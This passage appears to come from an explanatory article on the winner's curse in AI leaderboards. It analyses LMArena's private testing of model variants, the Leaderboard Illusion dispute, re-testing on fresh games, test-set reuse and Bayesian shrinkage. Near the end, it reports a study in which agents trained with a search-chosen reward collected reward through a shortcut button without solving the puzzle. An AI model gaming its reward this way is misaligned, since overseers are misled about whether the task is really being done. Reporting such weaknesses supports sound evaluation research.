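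A model's answer about who built it is weak evidence. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and two Nvidia models identified themselves as "Llama Nemotron" because Nvidia had built them from Meta's Llama. Some attributions also rest on very few answers. "Kronus" named Meta 73 times, but two of the seven "unicorn-engine" variants did so only once each. But a program that samples 150 games a day will also miss variants that the site rarely shows. The count is probably about right, and LMArena did not dispute it in its public list of errors in the paper.

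Meta's 27 variants may not all have been tries at the same rating. Llama 4 came in more than one size, so some variants may have been candidates for different releases. Others may have replaced variants that Meta had dropped.

### Whether companies choose by the score

Nobody outside the companies and LMArena has seen the private scores, so the evidence that companies use them to choose which variants to release is indirect. The rules allow it, since LMArena privately tells a company how its variants performed before the company decides what to release.

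*The Leaderboard Illusion* also cites rapid changes in first place in November 2024. A Gemini model from Google took the lead on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it back on the 21st. Google is unlikely to have developed two leading models in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once. This is decent evidence of parallel testing, but it doesn't show how Google chose which models to release.

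LMArena first answered publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that companies can't just report their highest score. Willison (2025), in the independent commentary *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that a company can look at all the scores first and then release the highest-scoring model. Willison is right that the rule doesn't prevent this. It only stops a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use.

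Companies presumably also consider other things when choosing a variant, such as running costs and their own tests, which reduces the overstatement. Let r be the correlation between the score a company uses to rank its variants and the noise in their Arena ratings. For N identical variants with rating noise σ, the overstatement is r · e_N · σ. The value of r is 1 for a company that uses only the Arena rating, and about 0.71 for one that gives equal weight to an equally noisy test of its own.

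### What the proof covers

The paper proves the third premise in an appendix. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant's rating is at most x. The ratings of N independent variants are all at most x with probability F(x)^N, so the highest rating exceeds an ordinary one by an average of

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power N makes it smaller when N is 2 or more, so the integral is positive unless every variant is certain to get the same rating.

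The proof is correct, but it concerns the winner's lead over the average variant, not how much the winner's rating overstates its strength. The result would hold even if the ratings contained no luck, because the best of several different models is better than a typical one. Showing that the published rating exceeds the winner's true strength requires the other proof, which compares the winner with the truly best candidate.

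The bias comes from choosing the highest score, and the method for fitting the Bradley-Terry model still works. The researchers also describe this choice as a violation of the model's assumptions, which wrongly suggests that the fitting method fails.

### 100 points or 50

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. They generated games, fitted ratings to them and recorded the highest rating as the number of variants rose to 50.

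The second version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates of the rating gain from testing many variants. The gain is about 100 points with 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points with 20 variants in the main text. These can't both be right, because adding variants can't lower the average highest rating. The appendix describing the simulation repeats the main text's figure, so that one stands. The 100-point figure looks like a leftover from the first version, which LMArena attacked. Neither figure is in the paper's abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, or in the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues. The slides present a different simulation, with two competing companies, and some tests on the real site.

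If each variant played 3,000 games, about 47 of the 50 points are real and 3 are luck, by the formulas that split a winner's lead. For 20 variants e_N is 1.87, so a gain of 50 points implies that the simulated ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Noise over 3,000 games has a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so nearly all the variation came from real differences.

In the same appendix, the researchers work through a case with 50 variants, 3,000 games each and a spread of true strength of 20 points, and calculate a "bias" of about 56 points. They use the upper bound √(2 ln N) instead of e_N and leave out the noise. The exact average is 47 points, of which about 4 are due to luck. The researchers conclude that the bias would never vanish, however many games the variants played. But after unlimited games, the top variant would lead only because it really is better than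 the others, so its rating would be accurate.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena answered in a blog post, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and in a short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. On the effect of private testing, it made four main points:

- The result of the simulation depends on how much the variants differ, and the researchers chose that number arbitrarily.
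- The simulation mixes two things, real differences between variants and luck in their ratings. Helping a company find its best model is part of a leaderboard's job.
- In LMArena's own simulation, which used identical variants and started from real Arena data, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.
- Visitors keep voting after the release, and these fresh votes soon remove whatever luck helped the winner.

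Another criticism in the note was that the researchers had only drawn numbers from a bell curve, without using the Bradley-Terry model. The second version of the paper describes simulated games and fitted ratings, which would answer that criticism.

The objection to the arbitrary spread is fair, because nearly all of the 50 points follow from it. But LMArena was much better placed to measure the spread, because it had the private ratings of every variant that companies had tested. Neither the blog post nor the note gives a figure for it.

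LMArena's own simulation also depends on its choice to use identical variants. When no variant is better than the others, picking the top one brings no real gain and the overstatement is as large as possible, so the 11 points are close to the maximum for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

Fresh votes correct an inflated score in the long run, but they don't help on the day of release. LMArena had until then announced a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A launch score could therefore be based entirely on the votes that had led the company to choose that variant. Later votes reduce the effect of luck only gradually unless the site discards the old ones.

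### Why 11 points and not 14

The noise formula gives a check on LMArena's figure. After 3,000 even games the noise is 6.3 points, so the top-rated of 50 identical variants should be overrated by about 14 points. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case, again because it uses the upper bound.

Ties could explain why LMArena's estimate was lower. If a third of the games between equal models end in a tie, the noise falls by about 18% and the overstatement falls to just under 12 points. Real opponents are not all equally strong, which raises the noise a little, so this only roughly matches LMArena's figure. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck are still close, at 11 and 18 points for identical variants, with the exact formula in between. The larger gap in the public argument, between 100 points and 11, arose mostly because one side counted real differences between variants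 and the other excluded them.

A model rated 14 points too high will win about 50% of its games against an opponent it is predicted to beat 52% of the time. No user would notice the difference, but 14 points can change the model's rank. If two models have each played 3,000 games against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of the gap between them is about 9 points. Yang and Chen found that most neighbouring models near the top were less than 1.4 standard errors apart, which would be under 13 points here, so a lucky winner could pass a neighbour or two. The fourth premise therefore holds for close rivals but not for models 50 points apart, unless the variants themselves differ.

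The figure of 3,000 votes is also high, since the site's later policies allow it to list a model after 1,000. With 1,000 even games each, the best of 50 identical variants would be overrated by about 25 points.

### Two copies of the same model

The researchers also tried private testing on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that answers questions about images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 (interval about 1031 to 1074) and the other scored 1069 (interval about 1046 to 1092 at its widest). Four other models ranked between them.

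LMArena, which quoted the lower score as 1054, pointed out that the intervals overlap and that the difference is within the expected noise. Overlapping intervals are not a proper test of a difference, but the standard deviation of the difference can be calculated from them. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the difference between the two has one of about 15. The observed difference of 17 points is therefore 1.1 standard deviations. Two identical models would differ by at least that much about 27% of the time, and by 12 points on average.

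The gap between the two scores is no larger than chance could produce, and chance must have caused it because the models were the same. LMArena and the researchers are both right, since nothing was wrong with the ratings, but a company allowed to keep the higher one would still have benefited. The best estimate of the copies' shared strength is roughly the average of the two scores, about 1060, so publishing 1069 would have overstated it by 8 or 9 points. On average, taking the higher of two such ratings adds about 6 points.

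A second test used two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release, each slightly better on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Their intervals imply that the difference has a standard deviation of about 17 points, so two equally strong models would show a gap of at least 38 by luck only about 3% of the time. The site's voters probably do prefer the higher-rated version, but the size of the true gap is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 72 points.

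This second test is the paper's "realistic estimate" of what a company gains from multiple submissions. It is realistic, but most of what it measures is probably a real improvement. It also suggests that the spread assumed in the appendix was not absurd. If variants have a spread of 20 points, two of them tested this way would differ by about 26 points on average, and 38 would be nothing unusual. (One pair of models can't settle the matter.)

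### How much a company gains, and how much of it is luck

When a company tests 27 variants and releases the highest-rated, the split between skill and luck in the winner's lead depends on how much the variants differ and how many votes each one gets. The table assumes evenly matched games, no ties, and luck that is independent across variants. The last assumption is roughly true on a site where variants play separate games. Both gains are measured from the average variant.

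| Votes per variant | Spread of true strength | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 38 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 35 | 11 |

A company that tests 27 distinct models learns which one voters like best, but if the 27 are near-copies, the top one's lead is mostly luck, and the luck adds little to its rating.

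A real gain in Arena rating means that the Arena's voters prefer the model more often. The Llama 4 model that Meta had customised for human preference may well have deserved its high rating from those voters. People complained because the public couldn't download that model.

Private tests also give a company data that can improve its later models. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a Cohere model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the Arena data had not made them more knowledgeable.

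By the Elo formula, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points, more than ten times what luck could produce among 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes. LMArena objected that the test used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human votes, and that it did not measure scores on the live site. The size of the gain may indeed be different there. A copy trained without any Arena data is also a weak starting point, and companies with plenty of similar conversations of their own would presumably gain less. But training on the voters' questions plausibly helps a model win their votes, and if so, it raises the model's true strength as judged by those voters, an advantage that no correction for luck would remove.

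### Who gets to test

The researchers saw no private variants from academic labs between January and March 2025, and only one from a small startup, Reka. They inferred that LMArena had told only certain companies about private testing, and they called the policy "undisclosed". They say they learned of it only in November 2024, when they asked LMArena why it showed one of their models so rarely.

LMArena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models on March 1, 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because Cohere first submitted private variants that winter, partly for the study LMArena was responding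 to.

The word "undisclosed" is too strong for private testing itself. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, so the existing policy evidently didn't say so. A small lab that read the rules could have learned that it was allowed to test an unreleased model, but not realised that a competitor was testing 27. The fifth premise therefore accurately describes who used the option, but there is little evidence that LMArena deliberately kept others out.

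Unequal testing changes the ranking even if luck plays no part. Suppose company A's variants have an average true strength of 1400 and company B's average 1420, both with a spread of 20 points. A tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and releases the highest-rated, while B releases one without testing. On average, A's model will have a rating of 1442 and a true strength of 1438, while B's will have 1420 for both. A's model belongs in first place because it is the better of the two released models, but that doesn't show that A is better at building models. If B had also tested 27 variants and released the highest-rated, its model would have had an average true strength of 1458.

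Luck, by contrast, can put the weaker model first. If A's 27 variants all have a true strength of 1400 and B's single model has a true strength of 1410, A's published rating averages 1413. A then leads by 3 points on average with a model that is 10 points worse. The paper's two-company simulation, in which a weaker family overtakes a stronger one, doesn't separate these cases.

### How the rules have changed

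In its reply, LMArena promised to label a released model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before the release. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A score would get no label if the company had tested 10 or fewer variants, although the best of 10 identical variants is still overrated by about 10 points after 3,000 votes each.

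By the middle of 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a page that has since been replaced, expressly allowed all providers to test multiple variants. A company received its private rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and it could withdraw a variant before the test was complete. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July 2025, all votes behind the public leaderboard. Outsiders can use those votes to recompute the published ratings, but they can't tell from them how many hidden variants a company tried.

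In its policy of September 8, 2025, LMArena (2025) widened the label and made it vaguer. Any score that includes votes from before a model's release is now "preliminary", however many variants the company tested. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify how many that is or whether the old votes still count toward the rating afterward.

By April 30, 2026, Arena had added rules that would have covered the Llama 4 case. A company can get a preliminary score before releasing a model if it publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

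Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late 2026, keeps these rules and tightens the definition of a public release. Companies may still test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", with no numerical limit. They still receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant during a test, so they can hide any number of bad results from models that aren't public. But the test of a public model can no longer be stopped once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score at the end.

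Arena has discarded old votes at least once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and on July 12 it recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards (code, images, documents and search) using only votes from July 1 onwards. The entry gives no reason, and the recalculation may have had nothing to do with private testing. But counting only votes cast from the day of a model's release onwards would remove all the luck that had helped a private variant get chosen.

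### Publishing every score or limiting the variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes two stricter remedies, neither of which Arena has adopted. The first would ban companies from retracting scores, so the result of every private variant would become permanently public. The second would limit the number of private variants, for example to three per company at a time.

Limiting how many variants a company can test would reduce the overrating caused by luck. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants is overrated by about 5 points, compared with 13 for the best of 27. But if the variants have a spread of 20 points, a company that can test only three gains 16 points of true strength, compared with 38 if it can test 27, so users get a weaker model. In one place the researchers suggest a limit on variants tested at the same time, which a company could satisfy by testing nine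 batches of three, one after another. In another they ask for a limit per model launch, which would prevent this if someone can determine which launch a variant belongs to.

Publishing all the scores would leave the winner's rating unchanged, and the company could still advertise it. But readers would know how many variants it had beaten, which Willison wanted in a footnote beside every top model. They could also estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, noise alone would give the ratings a standard deviation of about 6 points, so if the standard deviation were 20 points, most of the variation would be real.

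Companies have a reason to resist publishing the scores of unreleased variants, since competitors would see how their failed experiments did. But Arena could provide much of the benefit without naming or describing the variants. Next to the released variant's score, it could print the number of variants the company tested for that launch and the standard deviation of their ratings.

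## Testing the winner again on fresh games

The most direct remedy for the winner's curse is to choose the winner, have it play more games, and rate it from the new games alone. These games did not affect the choice, so the winner is as likely to be unlucky in them as lucky. Apart from the small distortion of the Elo scale, the new rating is right on average.

### Why the second rating is usually lower

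The winner's first rating is too high, on average, by its average luck in the games that selected it. Its luck in the fresh games averages zero whichever candidate won, because those games hadn't been played when the winner was chosen. Its true strength is the same in both sets of games, so its rating from the fresh games is lower, on average, by that same amount.

In the earlier example of 20 candidates, the winner's rating averages 1593 at first and 1534 on fresh games. If a winner rated 1593 plays another 75 games, its second rating will be lower than its first about 90% of the time. The model is as strong as before, but someone watching the leaderboard might conclude that it had got worse.

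The fresh games need new prompts too, because re-running the old ones removes only the luck in the answers.

### Scores before and after a re-test

Several experiments from 2026 report both the winner's original score and its score on re-testing, though mostly as percentages of correct answers instead of Elo ratings. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for ways to combine small language models that write code. The search ran each combination once, on 25 problems per generation, so solving one extra problem by luck raised a score by four percentage points. When the researchers averaged five new runs, scores fell by 5–7%. The best combination after re-testing did not come from the search with the highest original score.

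*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested GEPA, the prompt-evolving system, on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, GEPA appeared to improve accuracy at sorting questions by type by 38.8 percentage points, but the real gain was 19.2. For sorting bank customers' messages, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was about 1. With 256 selection questions, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

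Hu and Tang also had a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions, starting from a good version. Scores on the 16 questions used for selection rose by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on the other. On the 600 other questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second.

### Discarding the old games or pooling them

A leaderboard can rate the winner from the fresh games alone or add them to the old ones. Suppose the winner has a rating R₀ from n₀ selection games and a rating R₁ from n₁ fresh games. If the leaderboard fits all the games together, the pooled rating is approximately

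(n₀R₀ + n₁R₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

R₁ has no bias on average, so the remaining overstatement is

n₀ / (n₀ + n₁) × the original overstatement

When 3,000 old games are combined with 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the overstatement remains, which is the old games' share of the total. This formula applies only if old and fresh games are equally informative, the opponents and the judge stay the same, and the number of fresh games doesn't depend on their results. The ratings must also be fitted to all the games together, because a running Elo rating gives old games less and less weight.

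LMArena estimated that the best of 50 identical variants is overrated by 11 points after 3,000 votes. Removing the site's "provisional" label takes 2,000 fresh votes. If the site pools fresh votes with the original 3,000, those 2,000 reduce the overstatement to 6.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 30,000 fresh votes.

Discarding the old games removes all the bias at once, but leaves fewer games, so there is more noise. The table compares the two methods for the best of 27 identical variants, each with 3,000 old votes from even games. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise.

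| Fresh votes | Bias if pooled | Typical error if pooled | Typical error from fresh votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

For identical candidates, pooling the old and fresh votes gives the same typical error as using only the fresh votes when n₁ = n₀/(q − 2), where q is the average square of the highest of N standard normal draws. With 27 candidates, q is about 4.25, so discarding the old votes becomes better after about 1,300 fresh ones. With five candidates or fewer, q is below 2 and pooling always has the smaller typical error. Pooling also does better when the candidates differ in strength, because the old votes then overstate the winner's rating less.

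### Splitting the games already played

If a developer can't run more games, they can use half of the existing games to choose the winner and the other half to rate it. Cross-fitting then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Berman and colleagues recommend cross-fitting to remove bias when the options are similar, and the uncorrected estimate when one is clearly better. They also warn that when a company compares the winner with its existing version, cross-fitting adds noise that makes a real improvement harder to detect, and this may outweigh the benefit of removing the bias.

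Splitting can also measure the winner's curse in published results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for prompts found by random search. On a set of maths questions, the highest score was 3.06 points above the paper's reference value, and the score from a single split was 1.48 points above it. But much of that gap may not be luck, because the reference value is the average result of a rule that picks prompts partly at random, with a slight preference for higher scores. The rule would choose a prompt that scored 40% over one that scored 30% only about 52% of the time. The reference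 value is therefore close to the average prompt's score, and part of the winner's lead over it is real, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### How many fresh games to play

For even games without ties, the noise in the fresh rating is about 347/√n₁ points, so a chosen level of noise σ requires

n₁ ≈ (347/σ)²

That is about 300 games for a noise of 20 points, 1,200 for 10 points and 4,800 for 5 points.

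The earlier choice was between an existing model with a known strength of 1550 and a winner rated 1593 whose true strength was 1534. If the winner were rated again on 1,200 fresh games, it would look better than the existing model only about 5% of the time.

If the developer only needs to know which of the two models is stronger, the models can play each other. Measuring the gap this way takes a quarter as many games as having both play outside opponents, because every game involves both models and the estimate has only one source of noise. But the result may not hold against other opponents.

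Games reserved for retesting the winner can't be used to choose it. The table shows the effect for 20 candidates whose true strengths have a spread of 30 Elo points, with 2,000 games in total.

| Fresh games for the winner | Screening games per candidate | Winner's real lead over the average | Noise in its fresh rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 37 | (no fresh rating) |
| 500 | 75 | 34 | 16 |
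| 1,000 | 50 | 29 | 11 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 22 | 9 |

Reserving a quarter of the games for confirmation yields a winner only about three points weaker, while reserving three quarters yields one about 14 points weaker. If the developer will use the winner whatever its rating, it makes sense to use all the games for screening. Confirmation is worthwhile when the rating itself affects a decision, such as whether to replace an existing model.

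Hu and Tang tested the first and the latest instructions on 64 fresh questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7. That error is still too large to detect a gain of a few points; detecting one would take a few hundred questions. They also tried requiring each new instruction to win on one half of a 16-question set and then beat the current instruction on the other half. Searches with this rule ended 1.6 points lower than searches that accepted any improvement, although the difference was within the noise.

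### Re-testing several finalists

A developer can re-test the top few candidates instead of only the winner and then choose again, so that the extra games also improve the choice. In the example with 2,000 games, giving all 20 candidates 100 games each produces a winner whose real lead over the average is 37 points. Giving each 50 games and then using the other 1,000 to re-test the top five raises that lead to about 42 points.

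But choosing among the finalists by their fresh ratings again favours the lucky ones. If five equally strong finalists play 200 fresh games each and the developer keeps the one with the highest fresh rating, that rating is on average 29 points too high (e₅ × 24.6). With two finalists playing 500 games each, it is on average 9 points too high.

The old games are still useful for choosing among the finalists. All the finalists have played the same number of games, so the one with the highest rating over old and new games together has the highest expected strength. In the example with 50 and then 200 games, that rating is about 23 points too high, compared with 49 when all 20 candidates play 100 games each. An unbiased rating requires a third set of games, played after the final choice.

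Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used this three-stage design to search for rewards that help an AI agent learn to solve small puzzles. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 rewards, training three agents per reward on each of two tasks. Metoyer then re-tested the top three rewards from each search with ten new agents per task, and re-tested the best of each three again with 20. The scores are average success rates during training.

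| Search | First score | Re-test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| Evolutionary | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Evolutionary | 0.68 | 0.50 | |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.63 | |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.62 | |

All three evolutionary finalists scored lower in the re-test, which reversed the order of the two searches. In the final test, the random search's winner fell from 0.63 to 0.58, as one would expect if the second choice had also favoured luck, while the evolutionary winner hardly changed. The random finalists had scored higher in the re-test, which the winner's curse can't explain. Metoyer suggests that each stage's random starting conditions may have been easier or harder for every reward, a form of luck shared by all the candidates. One experiment with so few finalists can't separate this shared luck from the winner's curse.

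Successive halving extends this idea over several rounds. Every candidate plays the same number of games, the lower-rated half drops out, and the survivors each play twice as many games in the next round. With 16 candidates and 2,000 games, the remaining candidates play about 31, 62, 125 and 250 games each in the four rounds, so each round uses about 500 games. The weakest candidates use few games, while the two finalists play nearly 470 each. A strong candidate can still be eliminated early by bad luck.

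Methods for best-arm identification (named after the arms of slot machines) decide after each result which candidate to test next, so that most games go to candidates that could still be the best. Hu and Tang name two prompt optimisers that work this way, ProTeGi and TRIPLE. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) examines a simpler way to reduce testing, in which the first ten candidates answer all 300 questions and later ones answer only 60. It concludes that the search can keep improving this way if the candidates share informative questions and their scores are comparable. These methods reduce the testing needed to choose a winner or make the choice more accurate, but the winner still has to be rated on fresh games.

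### Using the same confirmation set again

A set of prompts is fresh only the first time it is used. Suppose a developer tests each month's winner on the same 500 confirmation prompts and releases whichever version has scored highest so far. After a year, that version is the best of 12 on those prompts, so the winner's curse inflates its confirmation score too.

The bias can grow much faster when developers use earlier scores to design new candidates. On a test with 1,000 yes/no questions and hidden answers, someone who submits 100 sheets of random guesses will get a top score of about 54%. If they then reverse every sheet that scored below 50% and submit the majority answer to each question across the 100 sheets, they will score about 60%. On new questions, either submission would average 50%.

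Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions again and again and the organiser scores them on the same hidden data. If the organiser reveals every score, the possible error grows in proportion to √k, where k is the number of submissions. Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reveals less:

1. Keep a record of the contestant's best published score.
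2. When a new submission arrives, compare its score with that record.
3. If it is better by more than a fixed margin η, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a contestant can improve the record only about 1/η times. From most submissions, the contestant learns only that the score did not improve enough, which is little information to exploit. Blum and Hardt proved that with n hidden examples and a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is very likely to be at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant uses the feedback. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), which has the same form as the upper bound on the winner's curse for k identical candidates.

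The Ladder had only a small bias when Blum and Hardt deliberately tried to inflate the scores. But in a real competition on the website Kaggle, its ranking did not differ significantly from the ordinary one, because contestants had done little overfitting. Reusing a test set therefore doesn't always do much harm. The Ladder's guarantee weakens if one contestant opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

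Overrating is greatest when the question set is small. In Hu and Tang's searches, which used the same questions in every generation, the final instruction was overrated by about 14 percentage points with 16 questions and about 2 points with 256.

### Stopping when the rating looks good

Fresh games can also give a biased rating if the developer looks at the results to decide when to stop. Suppose the winner has a true strength of 1500. The developer plays 100 fresh games and stops if the rating is above 1500, but otherwise plays another 100 and calculates the rating from all 200. Good luck in the first 100 games then counts in full, while bad luck counts only half because it is averaged with the second 100. The final rating is 7 points too high on average.

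The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, test each proposed change in games between the old and new versions, and stop as soon as the evidence for or against the change is strong enough. This saves games, but according to the FAQ of Fishtest, their testing system, the Elo estimates of changes that pass are biased. The estimates are unbiased only when averaged over all changes, including those that failed. When the developers later measure the total progress in a separate match, it is usually less than the sum of the estimated gains. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* details the stopping rule and uses a special formula to estimate Elo from the finished tests.

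A developer can avoid this bias by fixing the number of fresh games in advance. If stopping early matters, as it does for Stockfish, the developer can use a test that stops early to decide whether to accept a candidate, then measure its strength in a separate match of fixed length.

### Flaws that fresh games repeat

Fresh games measure true strength under the same judge and against the same opponents, so any unfair advantage from either remains. In the example with 20 candidates, suppose the spread of 30 points comes from two independent sources: real quality, with a spread of 24 points, and the judge's taste for long answers, with a spread of 18 (24² + 18² = 30²). The winner's rated lead of 93 points then consists of about 60 points of luck, 12 points from the judge's taste and 22 points of quality. Fresh games remove the luck, but the winner stays about 34 points above the average, including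 the 12 points from the judge's taste, however many games are played.

The choice of test conditions can have the same effect. Fishtest starts its games from a fixed collection of opening positions, and according to its FAQ, a change chosen for its results on one collection may do worse on another.

Metoyer's final experiment is an extreme example of a weakness that re-testing missed. The reward chosen by the evolutionary search passed its re-tests, and new agents trained with it had an average success rate of 0.83 on one of the puzzles used to select it. When Metoyer added a button that gave the agents reward even if they didn't solve the puzzle, the success rate fell to 0.14. None of the earlier tests had included the button, so repeating them would never have revealed the weakness. To find such flaws, a developer has to change the judge, the opponents or the task.

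## Shrinking ratings towards the average

A developer who can't run more games can still lower the winner's rating by the amount that luck probably added. Shrinkage does this by moving every rating towards the group's average, and it moves noisy ratings the furthest.

### Combining the group average with the rating

Before a candidate has played, the best guess at its true strength T is the group average m, and this guess is typically wrong by τ, the spread of true strength. The games give a second estimate, the rating R, which is typically wrong by σ. If both errors follow bell curves, the probability of each value of T is proportional to

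exp(−(T − m)²/(2τ²)) · exp(−(R − T)²/(2σ²))

Statisticians call the first factor the prior, because it describes what the developer knew before the games. The product is another bell curve, and its peak is where

(T − m)/τ² = (R − T)/σ²

Solving for T gives the shrunken rating:

new rating = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (R − m)

Shrinking multiplies each rating's distance from the average by the reliability. In the example with 20 candidates (τ = 30, σ = 40), the reliability is 0.36, so the winner's distance above the average falls from 93 points to 34 and its rating falls from 1593 to 1534.

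The other 19 ratings improve too. The typical error of a rating falls from 40 points to 24. But shrinkage is biased against exceptional candidates. A candidate that is truly 60 points better than average has an expected shrunken rating only 22 points above average.

### Why the estimate already allows for selection

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. A lead of 93 points shrinks to 34 whether the developer tested 20 candidates or only one. The best of 20 has probably been luckier than a candidate picked at random, and the formula accounts for this by removing a fixed share of the lead, so higher-rated candidates lose more points. With 100 candidates instead of 20, the winner's rated lead averages 125 points, and shrinkage removes 80 points instead of 60.

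The statistician Philip Dawid gave a general argument for this in 1994. A Bayesian estimate, which combines a prior with the data, already uses every result. Those results determine which candidate came first, so knowing the winner adds no information. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the argument with simulated drug tests. Each run had ten drugs whose true effects had a spread of 1, measured with noise of 2, so the reliability was 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the best result in another 500. For each group, he fitted a line predicting the true effect from the measured one. The slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, so the same shrinkage suited both.

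Shrinkage also works when researchers select results in other ways. *Meta-analysis with a single study* compares ordinary and Bayesian estimates from simulated trials. Among the trials that reached statistical significance, the ordinary estimates exaggerated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. The Bayesian estimates were off by 0.01 on average, and their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

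### Wrong priors and missing results

In *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, Harville (2022) calls Dawid's position the conventional wisdom but says people generally find it paradoxical. The position is correct only if the prior describes the candidates accurately and the estimate uses all the results.

A wrong prior matters much more for a winner than for a typical candidate. If the developer in the example believes τ is 60, the winner's lead shrinks only to 64 points, about 30 too many. If the developer believes τ is 20, it shrinks to 19, about 15 too few. For a candidate picked at random, the error from either mistake averages out to zero, because the candidate is as likely to be below the average as above it. In a comment published under *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), Dawid warned that selection can enormously increase an estimate's sensitivity to the prior.

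A flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, is the worst case because it makes the reliability 1, so nothing shrinks. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 whose noisy measurements were furthest from zero. With a flat prior, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of all the quantities but only 65% of the selected ones. With the correct prior, the intervals contained the true value for 95% of the selected ones. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people's priors are generally too wide because they reflect ignorance, so some of the overstatement usually remains.

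Yekutieli's other example shows how missing results change an estimate. Students' true ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their exam scores add noise with the same standard deviation, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. A professor should estimate the ability of an admitted student with a score of 1 at 0.5, which is ordinary shrinkage. A school teacher has to predict the ability of every pupil, but is given only scores above 0. This is like letting each pupil retake the exam until they pass and then hiding the failures. A score of 1 now implies an ability of only about 0.1, because even weak pupils pass eventually.

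A developer who keeps re-rating the same model until it gets a good rating, and reports only the last attempt, is in the same position as the teacher. Shrinking that rating by the usual formula isn't enough. If all the attempts are available, the developer could fit them together and shrink the result.

### Estimating the spread of true strength

Developers rarely know τ in advance, but they can estimate it from the ratings. This approach is called empirical Bayes. The ratings' variance is τ² + σ² on average, and the number of games gives σ, so

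estimated τ² = variance of the ratings − σ²

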